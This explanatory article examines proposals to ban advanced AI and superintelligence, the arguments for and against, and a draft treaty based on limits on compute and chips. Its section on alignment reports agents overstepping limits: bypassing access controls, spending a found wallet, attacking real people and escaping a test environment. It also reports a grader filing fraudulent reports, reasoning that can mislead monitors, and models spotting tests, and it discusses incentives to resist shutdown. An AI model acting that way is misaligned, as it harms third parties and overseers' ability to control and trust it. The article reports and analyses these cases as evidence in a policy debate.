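# Banning advanced AI for fear of AGI: the case for prohibition and the objection that it overreacts

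## What does it mean to ban advanced AI?

A ban on advanced AI is a law or international agreement that forbids developing artificial intelligence above a certain level of ability, usually that of a capable human or well beyond. Computer scientists, campaign groups, religious leaders and some legislators have called for one. Their main reason is that people might lose control of such a system and humanity might not survive. Many leading AI companies openly aim to build such systems.

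People who talk about banning AI want different things. Some want a pause of a few months. Others want a prohibition that lasts until developers can meet set conditions, a permanent one, or a limit on only one dangerous use or capability. An argument against one of these proposals may not apply to another, so it helps to distinguish them.

### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as people across nearly all mental tasks. The same system could handle an office's bookkeeping, contracts and engineering drawings, each roughly as well as a competent employee.

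Superintelligence is AI that is much better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A chess program on a phone can already beat any grandmaster. A superintelligent system would have a similar lead over people in science, law, business and military planning.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers and society intend. A child paid for good marks may study or may copy from a neighbour, and parents who see only the marks cannot tell which. AI developers have a similar difficulty, because they use an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or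 how it would act in situations unlike its training. They also note that current models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Scher and colleagues put it at about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. If all eight billion people alive did one operation a second without stopping, they would need about sixteen million years to do that many.

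Compute matters here because officials can measure it. Nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be before it exists, but an inspector can count chips and hours. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), most researchers consider compute a good proxy for a model's power. But the proxy becomes less accurate over time, because better algorithms and data make it possible to build more capable models with the same amount of compute each year. A fixed limit therefore allows increasingly capable models.

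### The pause of 2023

The idea of stopping reached a wide public in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories would not act quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

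The halt was narrow. Existing products could stay on the market and most AI research could continue, since only a handful of developers could train anything larger than GPT-4. The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" or include a method for verifying that anyone had stopped. The institute suggested afterwards that a threshold of training compute might serve as the definition. The signatories also wanted new regulators, audits, tracking of large computing facilities and liability for harm, which the institute conceded would take longer than six months. The pause therefore looks more like a way to gather political will than a period in which anybody expected to solve alignment.

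When the press began covering the letter on 29 March, Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI built AI models. The count has since reached 31,810. Pranksters added some people to the early list who had never signed, and the institute tightened its checks.

Six months later the Future of Life Institute wrote in its newsletter that "a pause never materialized" and that the race between companies had only intensified. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* said more bluntly that the letter "didn't work". That is a fair judgement of the appeal, but it doesn't show whether a six-month pause would have made anything safer, because nobody paused. The episode suggests that an appeal to goodwill, without state backing, will not hold back companies that compete with one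 another. The institute already believed at the time that the laboratories might welcome a pause but felt pressure to keep training. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) credited it in *The Pause Letter* with starting a global debate.

### From a pause to a prohibition

Later in 2023, hundreds of experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The single-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but proposed no particular measure.

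Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went much further in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Soares had signed the 2023 letter. But if the book is right, a halt with an end date would do little good, because developers would resume with the same methods and little more understanding.

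The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" with no end date. The prohibition would remain until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

This is a conditional prohibition, which would stay in force until there is both scientific consensus and public buy-in at the same time. Agreement among scientists alone would not be enough to lift it. The text does not specify who would judge whether the conditions are met, how broad the consensus must be, or how to measure buy-in.

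The institute commissioned a poll of Americans for the launch. In it, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not support that conclusion, because people who did not support unregulated development may still want fast development under rules, or may have no view.

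The Statement's wording would prohibit only the development of superintelligence. It doesn't cover human-level AI, and the organisers want people to keep building controllable tools for health, energy and education. The boundary is unclear, though, because the Statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas the launch announcement uses "most". A system could well outperform everyone at most tasks some years before it did so at essentially all of them, and a law with the looser definition would apply that much sooner.

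A law against building something has to take effect before the thing exists, so it must restrict systems that fall short of it. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to show what a ban on superintelligence might look like. They would halt progress before anyone builds an AGI able to automate AI research, because such a system might produce a superintelligent one within months or a few years. They expect that the halt could last for decades, though people could keep using today's AI. In practice, then, a ban on superintelligence would probably ban some kinds of AGI too.

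Not everyone who signed the Statement accepts the word "ban". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed both it and the 2023 letter, says that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, since medicines regulators also forbid a product until its makers have shown that it is safe, and few people would say that they ban medicine. But a drug company knows what evidence it must bring and to whom, and the Statement is less definite about both. Development would be illegal until the conditions were met, and most readers will call that a ban. Nolan (2025) called it one when reporting the launch in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*. The blogger thezvi emphasized the words "For Now" in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

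The number of signatories is uncertain. The Statement's site shows 71,390, including 5,000 who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute (2025) announced more than 120,000 about a month after the launch, and its list of open letters gives 134,015. Even the lowest figure is more than double the count for the 2023 letter. These totals don't measure expert opinion, since any member of the public may sign. Only a small fraction of the signatories have expertise on the scientific question, among them Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI.

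### A ban for good

A permanent ban is a prohibition with no way of being lifted, either by design or in practice. It could stop the same work as a conditional prohibition and leave the same tools legal, and differ only in how long it lasts.

Neither the 2023 letter nor the Statement contains such a demand, but some signatories gave reasons that point towards one. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the Statement, said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If so, no scientific consensus on safety could ever form, and the first condition is impossible to meet. Bengio, who also signed the Statement, spoke in the same announcement of what researchers must work out in order "to safely advance toward superintelligence". He evidently expects, or at least allows for, an end to the prohibition.

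Campaigners also drop the conditions when they shorten the message. Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, a petition supporting a bill by the American senator Bernie Sanders, calls for banning superintelligence "outright" and pausing advanced AI development. It includes no condition for ending either measure, though a petitioner's summary is a poor guide to a bill's terms.

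### A limit on one use or capability

The remaining kind of proposal forbids one dangerous activity without restricting general progress. For example, a government might make it a crime to use AI to design a biological weapon. Developers could still make their models as powerful as they liked. Such a ban would normally have no end date, and doesn't need one because it restricts so little.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which trade unions, Christian organisations and AI campaign groups have endorsed, combines a limit of this sort with a conditional prohibition. The text, which also appears on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the 2025 Statement's two conditions for lifting the prohibition almost word for word. It also bans AI systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction, and has no clause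 for lifting these bans. The broad prohibition is therefore temporary while the narrow rules are permanent, which shows that a ban's scope and duration are separate choices.

In his September 2026 *Statement*, Aguirre asked every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also asked for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems building better AI systems. How much the halt would restrict depends largely on how self-improvement is defined. Scher and colleagues note that some large technology companies already credit AI with a substantial share of their code. If an AI company's use of AI to write the code for its next model counts as self-improvement, the halt would disrupt its routine work, but if only a process without human direction counts,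 the halt might have little effect on the company at first.

Some proposals fit none of these descriptions. Team Human, a campaign led by popular online video makers, calls in *#TeamHuman* for "a global slowdown through international agreements". A slowdown lets the work continue more slowly and makes nothing in particular illegal.

### Remedy, overreaction, or a future to avoid

Advocates consider a ban proportionate because they believe superintelligence is gravely dangerous and too little is known about how to control it. Their case holds only if catastrophe is likely enough to justify the drawbacks of a ban and a ban would lower the risk.

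Critics who call a ban an overreaction mean that it is stricter, broader or longer than the danger warrants. A person might accept a six-month ban but reject one lasting several decades, or accept a prohibition on superintelligence but object to a compute limit that restricts ordinary research. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed treaty would mean forgoing beneficial AI, giving up the American lead, imposing costs on industry and opening some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think racing ahead is worse.

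On a third view, a permanent ban would itself be a disaster. Philosophers who study such risks use the term "existential catastrophe" to mean either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Humanity might survive without ever building superintelligence and still lose most of its potential. This worry hardly applies to a six-month pause, but it applies fully to a permanent ban. It applies to a conditional prohibition in proportion to the chance that the conditions are never met.

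## Why do advocates think a ban is warranted?

Most advocates of prohibiting superintelligence argue in the same five steps:

1. Superintelligence may come soon.
2. Nobody knows how to align it.
3. If alignment fails, everyone could die, and nobody could undo the mistake.
4. Developers cannot stop alone, because their rivals would continue.
5. So governments must stop everyone.

The first four steps do not quite establish the conclusion that a ban is warranted. An advocate must also believe that milder rules would fail and that a ban could work. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, shares the fear but not the conclusion. Its researchers think that people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether, and they propose delaying it until 2040 to give the world time to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

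### How advocates put it

Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it understated the danger. In TIME that March, he wrote that he worried about "what happens after AI gets to smarter-than-human intelligence", and that nobody could calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lay. He and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, now want a ban that binds every country, because they believe that superhuman AI built anywhere would kill everyone. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, warns that some governments might be reckless enough to go ahead even if most understood the danger, so a treaty would need monitoring and strict enforcement. They have also published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, though they say they are not policymakers and do not know international law well.

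Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, writes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that there is "no technical solution in sight" that would keep people in control of AIs far more capable than themselves. He cites Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as saying that we understand maybe 3% of what happens inside AI models. There is no unit for measuring this, so the figure is best read as "very little". Miotti adds that solving this alignment problem would not be enough, because another company or country could rush ahead without using the solution. By September he was urging governments, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), not to wait for "another warning shot".

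Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary, compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. By contrast, Browne says, today's leading AI scientists report that they have "no technical means in sight" to control AI systems more intelligent than people. He also points out that a bomb cannot copy itself, improve itself or resist being switched off.

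AI researchers have nothing comparable to the equations that scientists in 1945 had for the reaction they feared, so nobody can calculate whether the danger is large or small. Not all leading AI scientists agree with Browne's summary. Bengio has often debated the question with Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, who sees it very differently. Browne's argument rests on the burden of proof, which he thinks should fall on whoever wants to build advanced AI.

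### How likely must extinction be?

Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. The estimates they list mostly date from 2023. In a survey that year of researchers from top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if somebody builds AI that outperforms people at all tasks. Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%.

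These figures do not all measure the risk of extinction, since many people might survive a catastrophe on the scale of civilization. Most respondents in the survey gave an answer below 10%. Each figure is also a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases. Still, the figures show that fear of extinction is common among people who know the technology well. Academics share this fear, so AI companies' desire for publicity would not fully explain it.

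A person can arrive at a 10% chance of extinction without being confident of any step in the argument. If somebody builds superintelligence, the chance of extinction is the chance that alignment fails multiplied by the chance that the failure kills everyone. Someone who gives each of these one chance in three gets 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%. That person thinks developers will probably succeed at alignment, and people would probably survive if they didn't. To arrive at 95%, a person would have to be about 97.5% sure of each.

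However, the result depends on how many steps one divides the story into. Someone who splits it into six and assigns each a one-in-three chance gets about one in 700. This arithmetic is useful for seeing what a person has to believe, but it is not evidence of the true risk.

The two positions require different things of an advocate:

| Step | An advocate who puts extinction at 10% | An advocate who thinks it nearly certain |
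|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence may come soon | Needs a fair chance that it will | Needs the same |
| Nobody knows how to align it | Must show that developers could well fail | Must show that developers will almost surely fail |
| Failure is fatal and irreversible | Must show that a failure could well kill everyone | Must show that people would survive hardly any failure |
| Developers cannot stop alone | Must show that rivals would continue | Must show the same |
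| Governments must stop everyone | Must show that a ban beats milder rules and is worth the lost benefits | Must show only that a ban could work |

Tamlyn Hunt, a philosopher, took the second position to its extreme in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He relied on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's conclusion that people can neither understand how AI works now nor predict what it will do. Any safeguard would therefore work only with some probability, and a superintelligent system would find even the smallest flaw in it. Yampolskiy told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of success from 1% to 2%, but Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

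Neither of them gave a calculation for these numbers, and Hunt moves too quickly from "no guarantee" to "no hope". Engineers cannot guarantee that a bridge will stand, either. Jan Leike, then responsible for safety at OpenAI, made roughly this point when he told Hunt that in the real world there is only "good enough" and "not good enough". Hunt's remedy, a pause for public debate, is also oddly mild, because it would hardly help if the odds were one in a trillion.

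Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and say that accepting it would be inconsistent with how society treats other dangers. The nuclear industry, for example, takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of about one chance in 10,000 a year of serious damage to a reactor's core. A 10% risk over ten years is roughly 1% a year, or a hundred times that benchmark, and damage to a reactor core may not kill anyone.

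The gap is so wide that the comparison holds even if the 10% is several times too high. But the 10% is an informed guess, whereas nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Regulators also license reactors that meet the standard instead of banning them all, so the comparison supports a strict safety requirement of the kind Russell sees in the 2025 Statement. The comparison also doesn't settle how much risk people should accept for very large benefits, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares to those of a dangerous but life-saving operation.

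### Is superintelligence coming soon?

In *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), Miotti wrote that many experts expected superintelligence within five years. Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median estimates of when AI will be able to automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

The AI Futures Project now expects advanced AI much sooner than it did. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that an AI system able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

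Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR thinks that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On these figures, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. However, METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and the estimate covers only one company. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and accept that their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

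METR also had extensive private data from Anthropic when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. This evidence is enough to support the first step of the argument, that superintelligence *may* come soon, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is a year or two away.

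Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course at Stanford on AI's social and economic impact, considers the scenario a science fiction trope. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, he argues that self-improvement cannot continue indefinitely, because nearly every process reaches a limit. A programmer may cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, then to a tenth of a second, but no browser can fetch a page before the user asks for it. Kaplan also thinks intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, so it makes little sense to compare a machine's with a person's.

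Kaplan's browser does reach a limit, but only after becoming a hundred times as fast. AI could likewise stop improving at a level far above ours. Bengio answered objections of this sort in 2024, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He wrote that what matters is what a system can achieve, whether or not we call it intelligent, and that science gives no reason to believe humans are the pinnacle of intelligence. He added that a company with one AI system as good as the top AI researchers could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it around the clock. Critics who only expect change to be slow, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, have an easier position to defend than Kaplan's.

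### Can developers align the AI they have?

No superintelligent system exists to test, so evidence for the second step has to come from weaker systems. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) did things nobody had authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

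In one case, a government website blocked a model's first request during a research task, but the model got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its written reasoning, and each time it carried on. Another model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned", and spent some. In the most recent case, from 6 October, an AI system assigned to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

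Bengio has suggested that training can teach models to cheat. If a scoring program doesn't detect the cheating, the model still gets the reward, and training then makes the same trick more likely. In the hospital case, the automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and monitoring, and no longer lets models use the live internet during training or evaluation.

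It is unclear whether nineteen cases is a lot, because OpenAI has not said how many runs went well. The count also depends partly on how hard the company has looked, since it began reporting under its present framework only in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested several models on the same hacking exercise, in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Nine of the ten were among 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) by Anthropic, the model's maker. In the worst case, Mythos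 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, and no harm resulted.

AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Nobody told the model to attack strangers, though a critic can fairly say that people told it to hack under permissive conditions.

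In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test in simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. AISI (2026) adds in its summary of the work that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave in ordinary use.

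Kaplan draws a different lesson from an earlier incident. After OpenAI disabled a model's safeguards and told it to attempt advanced attacks, the model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then finished the task and reported its results. Kaplan concludes that AI systems have no goals of their own, and that a superintelligent one would just wait for instructions.

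Kaplan is right that none of these incidents reveals an AI system with ambitions of its own, but the danger doesn't depend on such ambitions. Bengio imagines an AI with a goal and a set of rules about what it must not do. If a capable system can't easily reach the goal within the rules, he argues, it will search for ways to technically comply with them while defeating their purpose, much as a company's lawyers search for loopholes. The hospital case fits this account better than Kaplan's, since the model was doing research and had no orders to attack anything. Kaplan would reasonably call it a bug, but nobody yet knows how to remove bugs of this kind.

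Kaplan also finds it reassuring that users can read a chatbot's reasoning as it works. The AISI results make this less reassuring, because a monitor who reads a false justification may believe it.

There is some evidence that developers can reduce bad behaviour. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a report from early December that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents cheated far less than their rivals' in independent tests. The tests cannot settle whether those companies' methods would still work on a system much more capable than its makers.

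### Would a failure be fatal?

None of these incidents killed anyone. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

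The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Critics of a ban can cite the review as evidence that today's models are not an emergency. Advocates can reply that the models' limited capability is a poor safeguard because developers are spending billions to make them more capable.

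According to Scher and colleagues, a misaligned superintelligence might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a rival AI, or incidentally, while pursuing a goal that takes no account of human survival, as builders destroy an anthill. Bengio explains why such a system might resist control. Even a harmless goal can give an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. If it were capable enough, the surest way to stay on might be to control people or get rid of them.

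This is also why advocates expect no chance to correct a mistake. AISI could shut down its agents within an hour, and companies recall faulty cars, but people could not shut down or recall a system that was able to stop them.

Kaplan replies that the protection against malevolent AI is benevolent AI. Other AI systems might help to contain a dangerous one, which is a good reason to doubt that every failure would be fatal. But those systems would themselves have to be aligned, which raises the problem of the second step again.

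This step has the least evidence of the five. It depends on reasoning about a system that nobody has seen, so both near-certainty and a risk estimate as low as one in 10,000 are hard to defend.

### Could developers stop by themselves?

A company that stops developing advanced AI loses money and influence to those that carry on, and governments fear that a rival's army will get the technology first. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, natezsharpe writes that everyone might privately agree that the race is madness, yet nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead. Elon Musk, who called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him.

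The same reasoning applies to countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce a halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

A leading developer can slow down without a law. In November 2026, according to news reports that AI Forecast Ledger collected, Anthropic delayed training its next model because of concerns about safety and self-improvement, and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. OpenAI then joined its call to pace AI development, but made no specific commitment. A delay is much less than a halt, though, and Anthropic has not promised to stay behind if its competitors overtake it.

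Natezsharpe considers building AGI a reckless gamble, but thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor quite warranted yet. Drawing on the researcher Carl Shulman, he argues that a pause does more good the closer developers are to AGI, and that people would be less willing to agree to another if an early one achieved nothing. He would rather governments agree now on which warning signs should trigger a global pause. Miotti fears a pause triggered this way would come too late. As chips and algorithms improve, he says, building superintelligence may take so few resources that nobody could detect it.

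### Can governments ban something that does not exist?

Kaplan's claim that governments cannot ban what does not yet exist is wrong if taken literally. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit when no country had put one there. Bengio points out that laws and treaties take years or even decades to put in place, so governments that wait until AGI exists may have no time left to act.

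Kaplan's better point is that no test separates research that leads to superintelligence from research that doesn't. He concludes that governments would have to stop all of it and withdraw today's leading models. Scher and colleagues try to avoid this by limiting training compute, which would leave existing models in use. But they concede that nobody knows how much training is dangerous, so they propose a limit of 10²⁴ operations, low enough to prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. Kaplan is right that a workable ban would prohibit much more than superintelligence, though it need not prohibit everything.

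### Other reasons to stop

Some people might support a halt without believing that AI will escape control. Scher and colleagues mention several dangers from AI that does exactly what its owners want. Rapid automation could put masses of people out of work and destabilise economies. A country that feared losing its nuclear deterrent to a rival's AI might strike first. A government that used AI for surveillance, propaganda and policing on a large scale could become almost impossible to remove.

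Solving alignment would not resolve these worries, so people who hold them can support a ban without relying on the second step. Bengio makes the same point about power, arguing that even if scientists knew how to control a superintelligent system, the world would still lack institutions to prevent a person, company or government from abusing it.

These dangers, however, make a weaker case for outright prohibition. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive them, so there might be time to correct mistakes, and governments could try narrower remedies first. The dangers are also reasons for a different ban. AI that was merely as good as people at most office work could cause mass unemployment, so someone who fears for jobs has reason to stop AGI as well as superintelligence, and proof that superintelligence was safe and controllable would not reassure them.

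## How would an international ban work, and could it be enforced?

An international ban would work mainly by controlling computer chips. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories. Inspectors could therefore track them.

The most detailed design is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and Soares is its president, so the draft comes from people who already want a ban. It has fifteen articles, and Scher and colleagues say many of its numbers are only guesses. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the draft's limits.

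### Who would run it

The draft puts the United States and China in charge, because they lead in AI and a ban without either would soon fail. They would form an executive council, which other powers might join later. The council could act only when all its members agreed. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and keep the rules up to date. In an emergency, the technical body's director could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

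Taiwan complicates a ban because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

A country that suspected cheating could ask for a "challenge inspection", a visit to the site at 24 hours' notice, but the council would have to approve it unanimously. This is a weakness, because China and the United States, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, could each block inspections on their own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would still have their own intelligence services and all the technical body's data.

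### What the treaty would forbid

Under the draft, anyone could train a model with up to 10²² operations without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to submit their code and data, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the training in writing. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal unless the technical body made an exception for something like medical technology or self-driving cars.

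The monitored band is there partly as an early warning. If models trained within it became surprisingly capable, inspectors would learn that the limits were too high and could lower them.

A separate limit of 10²³ operations covers further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had released many of them for anyone to download. No treaty could recall the released models, and without this limit a developer could take one and keep improving it.

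The main limit is low by any standard, as this comparison shows:

| Training compute (operations) | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring begins under the draft treaty |
| 10²³ | The draft's limit on further training of existing models |
| 10²⁴ | The draft's limit on training new models |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI |
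| 10²⁵ | The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above this level |
| 10²⁶ | California's law SB 53 counts a model as "frontier" above this level |
| 10²⁷ | The limit in proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre |

The last row comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements. Miotti and Aguirre would require licences from 10²⁵ but prohibit nothing below 10²⁷. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence therefore differ by a factor of a thousand on where it should start.

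Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, because they think a limit set too high could be fatal. They do not claim that a model like DeepSeek-R1 is dangerous, and the treaty would deliberately forbid some harmless models.

### Why sixteen chips?

The draft allows nobody to keep more than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside a monitored site. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and it performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they achieve half of that in practice. Sixteen of them then perform

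16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

At that speed, the chips take 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, to perform 10²² operations, and about four years to perform 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume less precise arithmetic, which the chips can do twice as fast.

On either assumption, the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could reach the monitored band fairly quickly but would need years to exceed the main limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists, but many universities and start-ups would have to accept monitoring or keep their clusters very small.

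### Finding the chips

New chips are the easier part. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Inspectors at a few sites could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Treaty members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members, which would give them a reason to join. China is developing its own supply chain, but as a member it would have to open its factories to inspectors.

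Chips that people already own are harder to find. Governments would order owners to report them and check the reports against sales records, electricity use and satellite images. Large data centres could keep operating where they are, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a monitored building and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. The treaty's text gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but its appendix on finding chips expects the smallest clusters to take two years. Smuggling is a further problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

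Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, think hidden chips would be the greatest weakness of any international ban. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

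Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a computer program recognised every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. The table combines their findings with training times from Scher and colleagues, which I multiplied by a hundred for the third column.

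| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Very likely, and it would be difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 4 months | Probably, unless the owner concealed it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Doubtful, because its cooling resembles a hospital's or hotel's |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Unlikely, because it fits in a 12-metre container |
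| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Unlikely, but legal without monitoring |

A site too small for satellites to find reliably could thus break the treaty's main limit within two weeks. This matters less because Scher and colleagues set the limit well below the level they fear. If danger begins at 10²⁶, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would need about three years to reach it, and an informer might expose the site in that time.

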